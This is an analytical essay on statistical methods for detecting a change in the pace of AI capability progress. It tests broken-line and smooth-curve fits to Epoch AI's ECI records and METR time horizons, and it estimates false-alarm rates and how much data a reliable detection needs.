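The broken line had a lower AIC than a straight line (43.6 against 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4). Across 2,000 resampled sets of records, it had the lower AIC in 90% and the lower BIC in about 80%. These percentages measure how much the result depends on particular records. They are not a false alarm rate, because every resample comes from data that already contain the apparent bend. Estimating that rate requires data simulated from a straight line, as in Hansen's method.

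Epoch AI did not publish a likelihood ratio statistic, but its AIC figures are enough to calculate one. Since AIC is 2k − 2·ln L, the value of −2·ln L is 48.8 − 4 = 44.8 for the straight line and 43.6 − 8 = 35.6 for the broken one. The difference is 9.2, and the BIC figures give 9.1. How impressive this is depends on the threshold:

| Comparison | Threshold for a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| One extra constant, with the date fixed in advance | 3.8 |
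| Two extra constants, with no allowance for searching | 6.0 |
| Andrews's table, searching the middle 70% of the data | 8.7 |
| Andrews's table, searching the middle 90% of the data | 9.7 |

The break is close to the 5% significance boundary by Andrews's thresholds, which account for Epoch AI having searched roughly the middle 80% of its dates for the breakpoint. These thresholds are only a rough guide for a line fitted over time. The break looks convincing by the ordinary thresholds, but they don't account for the search.

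Davies's formula gives a similar answer. I calculated the test statistic by hand from the published scores and converted it to allow for the small sample. It starts at about −0.8 for the earliest candidate dates, climbs to 2.7 in April 2024 and falls to 0.9 for the latest. The rise and fall add up to about 5.3, and the formula then gives a two-sided p-value of about 2 × (0.0035 + 0.0276) = 0.06. Treating the date as known in advance would have given 0.007. Both p-values assume independent errors, which is doubtful for records.

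### Only six records before the break

Six of the 17 records come before 8 April 2024, and four of those fall within the first 97 days. Between December 2021 and March 2022, the record rose by 14.6 points, from DeepMind's Gopher to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Over the next two years, up to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, it rose by 8.6 points, or about 4 a year. The fitted slope of 8.3 combines a very steep start with a much flatter stretch that contains two records, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

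The early scores are also the least certain. Gopher's confidence interval is 27 points wide, and that of Gemini 3 Pro, the last record in the series, is 7 points wide. The six records before the break account for about 80% of the squared error left by the broken line. A least-squares fit gives every record equal weight, so its estimate of how slow progress used to be depends on the noisiest records. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions do not change substantially if it excludes the models from before 2023. This supports the speed-up, though a series that starts with GPT-4 has even fewer records before the break.

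### Smooth curves on the same records

Epoch AI did not try a smooth exponential on these records, but its published scores can be used to fit one by hand, along with a quadratic, and to extend each curve to two later dates. The last row gives the actual records, set by Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

| Curve fitted to the 17 records | AIC | BIC | Forecast for 9 June 2026 | Forecast for 9 November 2026 |
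|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 | 156.9 | 161.5 |
| Quadratic | 46.1 | 48.6 | 163.4 | 171.1 |
| Exponential | 45.6 | 48.1 | 164.9 | 173.8 |
| Broken line | 43.6 | 47.0 | 162.9 | 169.4 |
| Actual record | | | 162.5 | 174 |

The broken line scores best, but it beats the exponential by only 2.0 points on AIC and 1.1 on BIC. A standard small-sample correction to AIC, which penalizes each extra constant more heavily, reduces the lead to about half a point. The quadratic's slope rises steadily from 6 points a year at the start of the series to 16 at the end. The records therefore support either a sudden doubling of pace or a gradual acceleration.

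New records have not settled the question. The broken line gave the best forecast of the June 2026 record, within half a point, but its forecast of the November record was almost five points too low, and the exponential did best. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cautioned that the November record was "just one data point". Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates scores, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

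The straight line did badly at both dates. This is the best evidence that the pace changed, because nobody could have adjusted the curve to fit records that did not exist yet.

### Breaks in the time horizon

Epoch AI also fitted a broken line to METR's time horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, six months later than in the ECI and less than half as large. An independent analyst fitted a broken line to METR's records several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the points. The median break was in late April 2024, and 90% of the estimates fell between the start of 2023 and mid-May 2024.

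That spread understates the uncertainty because samples that each keep 80% of the same points overlap heavily, so their estimates agree more closely than estimates from fresh data would. For a well-behaved estimate, the spread from dropping a fifth of the points is about half the true standard error.

The series also has a gap of nearly three years before the suspected break. In the data that Epoch AI used, a GPT-3 model set a record in May 2020, and GPT-4 set the next one in March 2023. Two very early models therefore strongly influence the slope before the break, and through it the estimated date of the break.

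*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published in August 2025, placed the change later still. It put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On those figures, progress in 2024 was only slightly faster than before, and most of the speed-up came in 2025.

When METR later moved to a larger task set, the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new estimates for two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower, while GPT-5's was 55% higher and Claude Opus 4.5's was 11% higher. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones steepens the trend line, even though the models haven't changed. Revisions of this size could also create or remove a modest bend in the line.

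Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for failed human attempts and uncertainty in each task's length. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change it. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

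### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 with a fairer contest. It compared the six smooth fits listed earlier with a broken line and with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The broken line could drop its break if BIC preferred a straight one. The contest used four measures:

- the ECI, going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
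- an index combining several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools

The contest judged each curve by how well it predicted later results, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, the procedure was:

1. Fit every curve to the data up to June 2024.
2. Predict all the later points and record the errors.
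3. Add the next point to the fitting data, and fit and predict again.
4. Continue to the end of the series and compare the average errors.

Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. It scored each window by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss. A curve that missed three records by 1, 2 and 4 points would score √((1 + 4 + 16)/3), or about 2.6.

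Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. But several accelerating smooth curves also did well on all three, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. To see how stable the rankings were, it removed single points, or blocks containing a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether another curve then ranked first. It described this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

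On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such a restricted setting. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a break.

Cross-validation fits each curve's constants only to past data, but it doesn't remove hindsight from the choice of curves. Epoch AI chose them in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to fit separate lines for a type of model that nobody had yet released. The result shows that separating reasoning models from others is useful for describing what happened, but it is weaker evidence about whether an analyst could have detected the change at the time.

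### Were reasoning models the cause?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that had set records and another to ten non-reasoning ones. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. The reasoning line was already nearly five points higher on the day the first reasoning models came out. A broken line whose segments must join cannot represent both a jump and a steeper slope, so it has to start the steep segment too early or make it too steep.

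Epoch AI's break falls five months before that release, and three records by non-reasoning models come after the break, in the faster period. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the explanation than it looks. By hand calculation, moving the break to 12 September worsens the likelihood term by only 2.4 points, less than the 3.8 needed to reject a date at the 5% level. The same test does not reject any date from about September 2023 to November 2024. An analyst who had chosen the September release date in advance would have found a change in slope with a p-value of about 0.02.

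A more serious problem is that non-reasoning models seem to have sped up too. In Epoch AI's September data, their record score rose by only 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus. It then rose by 11.1 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which is close to the reasoning models' pace. The fitted rate of 6 points a year averages these two rates. GPT-4 is about three points above the fitted line, Claude 3 Opus almost three below it and GPT-4.5 two above it. This pattern is expected when a straight line is fitted to a trend that curves upwards.

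GPT-4 may account for part of this acceleration. If it was unusually strong for its date, other companies would have spent a year catching up, and the record would have stayed flat even while typical models improved. Any series of records that starts with a high outlier tends to rise slowly at first and then accelerate.

Developers also made several changes within a few months. Epoch AI lists greater use of computing power while a model is answering, more reinforcement learning after the main phase of training, and the written reasoning itself. Non-reasoning models can also benefit from the additional reinforcement learning, which might explain why they improved faster in 2024. The division into reasoning and non-reasoning models therefore probably reflects several related changes, and the scores are not enough to separate their effects.

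Growth in computing power is a less likely cause, because the growth of new capacity slowed while AI capability sped up. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Other work may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met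 the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Neither test has a comparable series from before 2024, so they cannot show whether progress on such work changed pace.

### Records rise when attempts multiply

Even if the typical model never improved, the best score would keep rising as companies released more models. Suppose that capabilities follow a normal distribution that does not change. The expected best of several independent draws, in standard deviations above the mean, is:

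| Number of draws | Expected maximum |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

At a steady rate of attempts, the record rises more and more slowly, because each new attempt has to beat a higher mark. A sudden increase in attempts can make it rise faster again. With ten attempts in the first year and ten in the second, the expected record rises by 0.33 standard deviations in the second year. With 80 attempts in the third year, it rises by another 0.64. The pace almost doubles, about the same ratio as in Epoch AI's fit, although the distribution of capability stays the same.

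More frequent releases also reduce the delay before progress becomes visible. Suppose capability inside the companies grows at a constant 10 points a year. If a new record appears once a year, the standing record is six months old on average and lags by about 5 points. If a new record appears every two months, the average lag is less than 1 point. Moving from yearly to two-monthly records would therefore raise the frontier series by about 4 points without any change in the underlying pace. GPT-4 held the ECI record for almost a year, while the records from April 2024 to November 2025 came about two months apart. By November 2025 the broken line was 11.5 points above its old trend, so shorter delays could explain perhaps a third of the apparent acceleration.

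Sports statisticians have met the same difficulty with records plotted against calendar time. Gembris, Taylor and Suter argued in *Trends and random fluctuations in athletics* (2002) that chance alone could account for much of the improvement in athletic records. In *The Citius End* (2008), Berthelot and colleagues analysed 3,263 world records set since the first modern Olympics and found that progress followed a piecewise exponential curve, in which the gains within each piece shrink as the record approaches a limit. They estimated that records had gone from 75% of their limits in 1896 to 99%. A new piece could reflect more competitors or better equipment as easily as a change in athletes' physiology.

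Erdil and Sevilla connected record trends to AI in *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023). They found that improvements in speedrunning records, the fastest times for finishing a video game, follow a power law. A forecast based on this pattern was more accurate than assuming the record would not change. The same approach also worked on machine-learning benchmarks, where they concluded that sudden large improvements were unlikely but possible. In their data, much of the progress in a record follows a smooth curve, so a run of new records is weak evidence of a regime change.

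Epoch AI's April contest partly guarded against these effects. One version of the data included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which excluded most of the growth in minor variants. Another drew straight lines between successive records and weighted each day equally, so that a cluster of releases would not count as faster progress. The main conclusions held in every version, so growth in the number of attempts is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration. However, these adjustments cannot remove any effect from companies training more candidate models internally and releasing only the best.

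### A shared flaw in the two measures

The ECI and the time horizon both indicate that progress sped up in 2024, but they are not independent evidence. They cover many of the same models, and both depend on a mix of tests that changes from the low end of the scale to the high end.

Part of the ECI's acceleration may come from changes in its benchmarks. From 2024 onwards, researchers published many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models well. In the ECI formula, σ(α(C − D)), these newer benchmarks have slopes α about 1.5 times those of the older ones. Scores can rise rapidly because capability C is growing quickly or because α is large. The calculation can separate the two only by assuming that all benchmarks follow the same S-shape once shifted and stretched. If that assumption fails, or if the new tests have shifted the index towards the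 models' strengths, part of the acceleration comes from how the index measures capability.

METR's time horizon could have a similar flaw, because its task suite combines very short software actions with much longer tasks. If success on the longer tasks is more sensitive to a model's ability, steady progress would raise the time horizon slowly across the short tasks and faster across the long ones. WeirdML is a single benchmark and shows no acceleration, which fits this explanation.

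The timing fits less well. The join between the short and long tasks is at an average score of about 25%. In the data that Epoch AI used, GPT-4 had already passed that point in March 2023, with a score of 36%, a year before the earliest break that analysts usually propose. But with so few earlier models, fitting a broken line might put a bend caused by the join in the wrong year.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to fit a flexible curve, instead of a straight line, relating task length to difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely increased with length for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

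This distortion should have made progress look faster before the October 2024 break than after it. The record horizon rose from 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, all within the easy stretch, and doubled about every 240 days. It then rose to 289 minutes by November 2025, doubling about every 120 days over a harder stretch. Correcting for difficulty would make the acceleration larger. So Fithian's result is evidence that the acceleration in the time horizon isn't a measurement artefact, but it isn't evidence about the ECI.

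### A second change of pace?

By late 2026, forecasters were debating another acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress since October 2025 is roughly double its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

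The records of all companies together show a smaller change. In Epoch AI's September data, the record rose at 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, then 1.4 times as fast, at 18.2 points a year, until June 2026. But the October 2025 record, GPT-5 Pro, was about two points below the reasoning line, further from it than any other record, so any comparison that starts there will make later progress look faster. Epoch AI described the reasoning trend as linear over the whole period to June.

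The record stayed the same for the rest of the summer after June 2026, then rose sharply. The line predicted a score of about 168 for 9 November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that interval. Even if the trend has not changed, one record in twenty should be that high.

Revisions to the index are large enough to matter here. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder, a score of 166, while the November account by Bogaart and colleagues gives it 169. The three-point difference equals about two and a half months of progress at the reasoning models' pace. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method with better-justified uncertainty estimates. A new test for a break should include that uncertainty in the fitted date instead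 of treating each score as exact.

The time horizon is currently little help in detecting a break, because the tasks are too easy for the best models. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days, so only a very large break would be detectable from this estimate.

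METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. If a time horizon did so, that would mean no new break. Longer tasks should eventually show whether the time-horizon trend has steepened, provided METR also tests enough older models on them to rule out a bend caused by the new tasks.

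## How much data does a trustworthy detection need, and how often would it be a false alarm?

The ECI's 17 records are too few and too noisy to distinguish a broken line from a smooth curve. Researchers can measure how much this limits detection by simulating data with and without a known speed-up and counting how often a method gives the right answer. In the main simulation of AI progress, the method found speed-ups quickly but also raised many false alarms. A short formula helps explain this result. It also implies that proving a trend has a sharp corner takes about 16 times as much data as proving it bends.

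### Artificial progress with a known speed-up

Ho and colleagues wanted to know whether their capability scale could reveal a sudden doubling of pace. With their example settings, the simulation works like this:

1. Scatter the release dates of 600 imaginary models over ten years.
2. Give each model a true capability that rises in a straight line until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and several times as fast afterwards. Add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 units.
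3. Create 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises at the original pace throughout.
4. Test each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and discard scores below 5% or above 95%.
5. Estimate the models' capabilities from the remaining scores, as for real models.
6. Fit a broken line, mainly to the record-setting models, with the breakpoint estimated from the data. Report an acceleration if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a threshold.

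The real frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so an error of 0.05 units is worth about a month of progress.

With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 4 times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up hardly mattered, and the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

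Ho and colleagues then ran the method on artificial data with no speed-up. It still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, and describe their method as fairly ad hoc.

Fast detection and frequent false alarms probably both come from estimating slopes on short segments. A method that detects a change within three months has to rely on a slope estimated from three months of data, and a few lucky releases can make that slope steep.

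The threshold of 2 can also make the method miss a real doubling. On real data, the method found a ratio of 1.95 with a break in April 2024, just short of the threshold, so it did not report an acceleration. If the true ratio is exactly 2, random errors will put the estimate below 2 about half the time, however much data there is. Lowering the threshold would catch more real doublings but cause more false alarms.

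The artificial data were also more plentiful than real data. By hand calculation, the example settings produce more than ten records a year, while the ECI series averages about four. The main text and the appendix list different settings, so it is unclear which produced the headline results. The printed formula also adds noise to capabilities only before the speed-up. This may be a misprint, but if the code did the same, detection would look easier than it is.

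### What an alarm is worth

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common real changes are as well as on the false alarm rate, so a false alarm rate of 38% does not mean that 38% of alarms are false. A forecaster who thinks the pace changes about once in five years, and checks every six months, should start with a probability of about 10% that it changed in the last six months.

Ho and colleagues measured how long detection takes, so the detection rate here is an assumption: suppose the method catches 90% of real changes. In 1,000 such periods, 100 contain a real change, and the method reports 90 of them. The other 900 contain no change, but the method raises an alarm in 38% of them, or 342. Of the 432 alarms, only 90 are real, which is 21%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

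0.10 × 0.90 ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.21

An alarm therefore raises the forecaster's probability of a real change from 10% to about 20%, so a change is still unlikely. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the probability to about 2%.

| False alarm rate | Chance the change is real, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 16% | 63% |
| 38% | 21% | 70% |
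| 14% | 42% | 87% |
| 5% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 91% | 99% |

A forecaster with a good reason to expect a change, such as a new training method, can start from a higher probability and put more trust in the same alarm. That reason must come from something other than the bend, or the forecaster counts the same evidence twice.

Checking repeatedly creates more false alarms. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, testing ten unrelated series gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Monthly checks of a single series overlap, so their false alarms build up more slowly. Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics that sets thresholds for data that analysts check as it arrives.

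### How large a change can the data reveal?

The following rule is a hand calculation, not a published result. It assumes n evenly spaced points over a range R, independent errors with standard deviation σ, and a break at a known position in the middle.

Put the middle at x = 0. The hinge max(0, x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The straight line can absorb the x/2, so only |x|/2 carries information about a change in slope. Since |x| runs evenly from 0 to R/2, its variance is (R/2)²/12, or R²/48, and the variance of |x|/2 is R²/192. Over n points, this gives a standard error for the change in slope of

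√192·σ/(R·√n) ≈ 13.9·σ/(R·√n)

Dividing the change in slope by this standard error shows how large the change is relative to the noise. Doubling the range R halves the standard error, which would otherwise take four times as many points.

If the analyst searched for the breakpoint, the estimated ratio has to be at least about 3 to be significant, since the square root of Andrews's threshold of 8.7 is 2.9. If the true ratio is 3, noise will push the estimate below that level half the time. A true ratio of 4 is detected about 84% of the time, and a true ratio of 2 only about 16% of the time.

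The table shows the rule applied to the 1999 men's running records, the ECI series and a hypothetical scaling experiment. In the experiment, ten training runs cover four orders of magnitude of compute, the noise is 1%, and the exponent changes by 0.01. For the records and the training runs, R is a natural logarithm.

| | Running records | ECI records | Scaling experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, n | 11 | 17 | 10 |
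| Range, R | 5.97 | 3.95 years | 9.21 |
| Noise, σ | about 0.01 | 2.85 points | 0.01 |
| Change in slope | 0.093 | 7.2 points a year | 0.01 |
| Standard error | 0.0070 | 2.4 | 0.0048 |
| Ratio for a bend | 13 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Ratio for a corner instead of a parabola | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The bend in the running records is beyond doubt, but the bend in the ECI is borderline, as it was in the formal tests. The ECI noise estimate comes from the published AIC of the broken line, which has four fitted constants and so follows the 17 data points more closely than the true trend would. Correcting for this raises the noise to about 3.3 ECI points and lowers the ratio to 2.6.

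The scaling experiment would usually miss the change in its exponent. Any change it did detect would be overestimated, because an estimate has to be at least 40% too large to reach a ratio of 3. For a ratio of 4, the experiment would need 37 runs, and the ECI series would need 31 records over the same four years.

The last row of the table uses the earlier result that only 1/16 of the squared error can distinguish a central corner from a parabola. This divides the ratio by 4 and multiplies the data needed by 16. Reaching a ratio of 4 would then take about 490 ECI records or 580 training runs. For running, it would take only 16 evenly spaced events, but the real events have a gap where the corner would be.

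These figures are optimistic in several ways. A break away from the middle leaves one of the segments short. If the break comes a fraction p of the way along, the standard error grows by a factor of

1/[4p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

This factor is 1.2 for the men's running records, which leaves their ratio above 10. It is 1.5 for a break a quarter of the way from either end, and 4.6 for a break in the last tenth of the data. Forecasters most want to find recent breaks, which are the hardest to detect.

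Uneven spacing usually hurts too. If all the points fall in the middle half of the range, R is in effect halved and the standard error doubles. But researchers who control the experiment can put a quarter of the runs at each end and half at the suspected break, which lowers the 13.9 to 8, so they need only a third as many runs. The drawback is that a parabola can fit the results at any three positions, so this design can't show whether the bend is a corner or a smooth curve.

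Dependent errors reduce the effective number of points. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, n points give about as much information as n/3 independent ones, which lowers the ECI's ratio from 3.0 to 1.7. Such dependence is easy to miss. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two unreleased models in METR's analysis of Anthropic shared dates with public models, and took them to be versions of the same underlying model. If so, they add less new information than separately trained models would.

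### How soon after a speed-up could anyone know?

For a recent break after a long steady trend, the same calculation gives a waiting time. Let r be the number of points a year and d the change in slope. The time s, in years, until the ratio reaches 4 is about

s = (6.9·σ/(d·√r))^(2/3)

With 60 models a year and the noise level in Ho and colleagues' example, a doubling of pace should take two to three months to detect, which matches their simulations. Eight times as much noise should make detection take 8^(2/3), or 4, times as long, close to the 4.1 they found. The agreement may be partly luck, since they used a threshold on the ratio of slopes instead of a significance test.

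Their results don't match the formula on how the size of the acceleration affects detection time. A fourfold speed-up changes the slope three times as much as a doubling does, so by the formula it should be detected in about half the time. They may have raised the threshold along with the size of the acceleration. Noise may also have triggered many of the early alarms, in which case the true size would make little difference.

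Real records arrive more slowly than simulated models. With six ECI records a year and noise of 2.85 points, a doubling in the growth rate from 15 to 30 points a year would take about eight months to detect. With noise of about 1.6 points, the scatter of only the records after April 2024, it would take about five months. A 1.4-fold speed-up, which METR found when it included models from all developers, would take between 10 and 15 months to detect.

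Safety thresholds can require an answer sooner. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold that a company crosses when AI speeds up progress to five times the baseline rate for at least three months. They interpret Anthropic's threshold of twice the baseline rate as an average over a year, and show that both thresholds amount to one extra year of progress at the baseline rate.

They measure the current rate from just two models, dividing the gain in score by the time between releases. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on the company's version of the ECI in April 2026. Progress since Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier with a score of 145, was 2.66 times the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year. Progress since Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days earlier with a score of 152, was 3.29 times the baseline. If each score had an error of 2 points, the second rate would be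 uncertain by about 17 points a year, as much as the baseline rate. The first would be uncertain by about 8 points a year, so requiring at least three months between models is sensible.

Even with extensive access to data, it may be unclear whether a model near a threshold has crossed it. METR used private company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

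### Looking for a "jolt"

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) reports much better results from a different simulation. It tests a detector for a "jolt", which is an increase in the acceleration of AI progress, or a positive third derivative of capability. The detector smooths the data, estimates the derivatives, and combines the height, shape and duration of the apparent jolt.

| Noise | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
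|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

At the high noise level, an alarm would raise a 10% starting probability to 39%. But Orban does not define the noise levels in the paper, so a forecaster cannot tell which row applies to real AI data. All the tests use artificial curves, and Orban acknowledges that the method has not yet been validated on real data.

Defining a jolt by the sign of the third derivative also fails to distinguish an abrupt change of pace from steady growth. An ordinary exponential, e^(kt), has the third derivative k³·e^(kt), which is always positive, so steady exponential growth counts as a jolt. A straight line that suddenly doubles its slope has a third derivative of zero on both sides of the break.

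Estimating a third derivative also magnifies noise. A direct estimate from four equally spaced records multiplies the error in each record by √20 and divides it by the cube of the spacing. At six records a year, an error of 1 point becomes about 970 points per year cubed. By comparison, an exponential whose slope rises from 6 to 16 points a year over four years has a true third derivative of about 1 point per year cubed at the end. Smoothing reduces the error, but the estimate then depends heavily on the smoothing method.

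### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster who suspects a break can take five steps, in this order.

Analysts should write down the metric, the models to include, the competing curves and the rule for choosing between them before looking at the latest data. The curves should include a straight line, a quadratic, an exponential, a broken line, and a jump with or without a change in slope. dprkay found that a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits METR's graph of Anthropic's progress quite well.

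The choice of analysis can matter more than random error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates as low as 1.1, well below that interval.

Simulating data without a break makes it possible to choose a threshold at which no more than 5% of the simulated series raise an alarm. The simulation uses Hansen's method but builds in any dependence between errors. If the real series contains only records, the simulation covers all the models and then selects the records.

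A second set of simulations uses the best smooth curve in place of the straight line, to show how often gradual acceleration would be mistaken for a sharp break. A third set, with a real break of the suspected size, gives the detection rate. If that rate is low, the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that there was no break.

A trustworthy comparison fits every curve to the earlier data and tests its predictions on held-out later points, as Epoch AI did in its contest. This is necessary because very different curves can fit the same past data, and only predictions for new models can show which curve forecasts better. For example, METR's exponential trend for 15 record-setting models has an R² of 0.98, yet *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses the same models to argue for a competing hypothesis.

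**Checking a second metric can help confirm a detection.** If two metrics had independent errors, and each had a 38% false alarm rate and a 90% detection rate, alarms in both would raise the probability of a regime change from 10% to 38%. With a 5% false alarm rate for each, the probability would rise to 97%. Metrics that cover the same models and similar tasks provide much less confirmation.

Revenue doesn't depend on benchmark scores, but it can still produce false alarms. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing roughly 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's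 growth does. Forecasters should therefore plot each company's revenue as well as the total.

Researchers should test a suspected cause of a break with data on that cause that do not come from the capability scores. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether the inputs to AI research changed, since a jump in computing power at the time of the break would point to compute as the cause. METR checked training compute at Anthropic and is confident that faster growth in that compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

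nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, later offered another explanation. In the public ECI scores, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps both companies got the same one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it later. Ruling out faster growth in total training compute does not rule this out, because a company can shift compute from one kind of training to another. Records of how much reinforcement learning Anthropic did, and when, would help to separate the two explanations.
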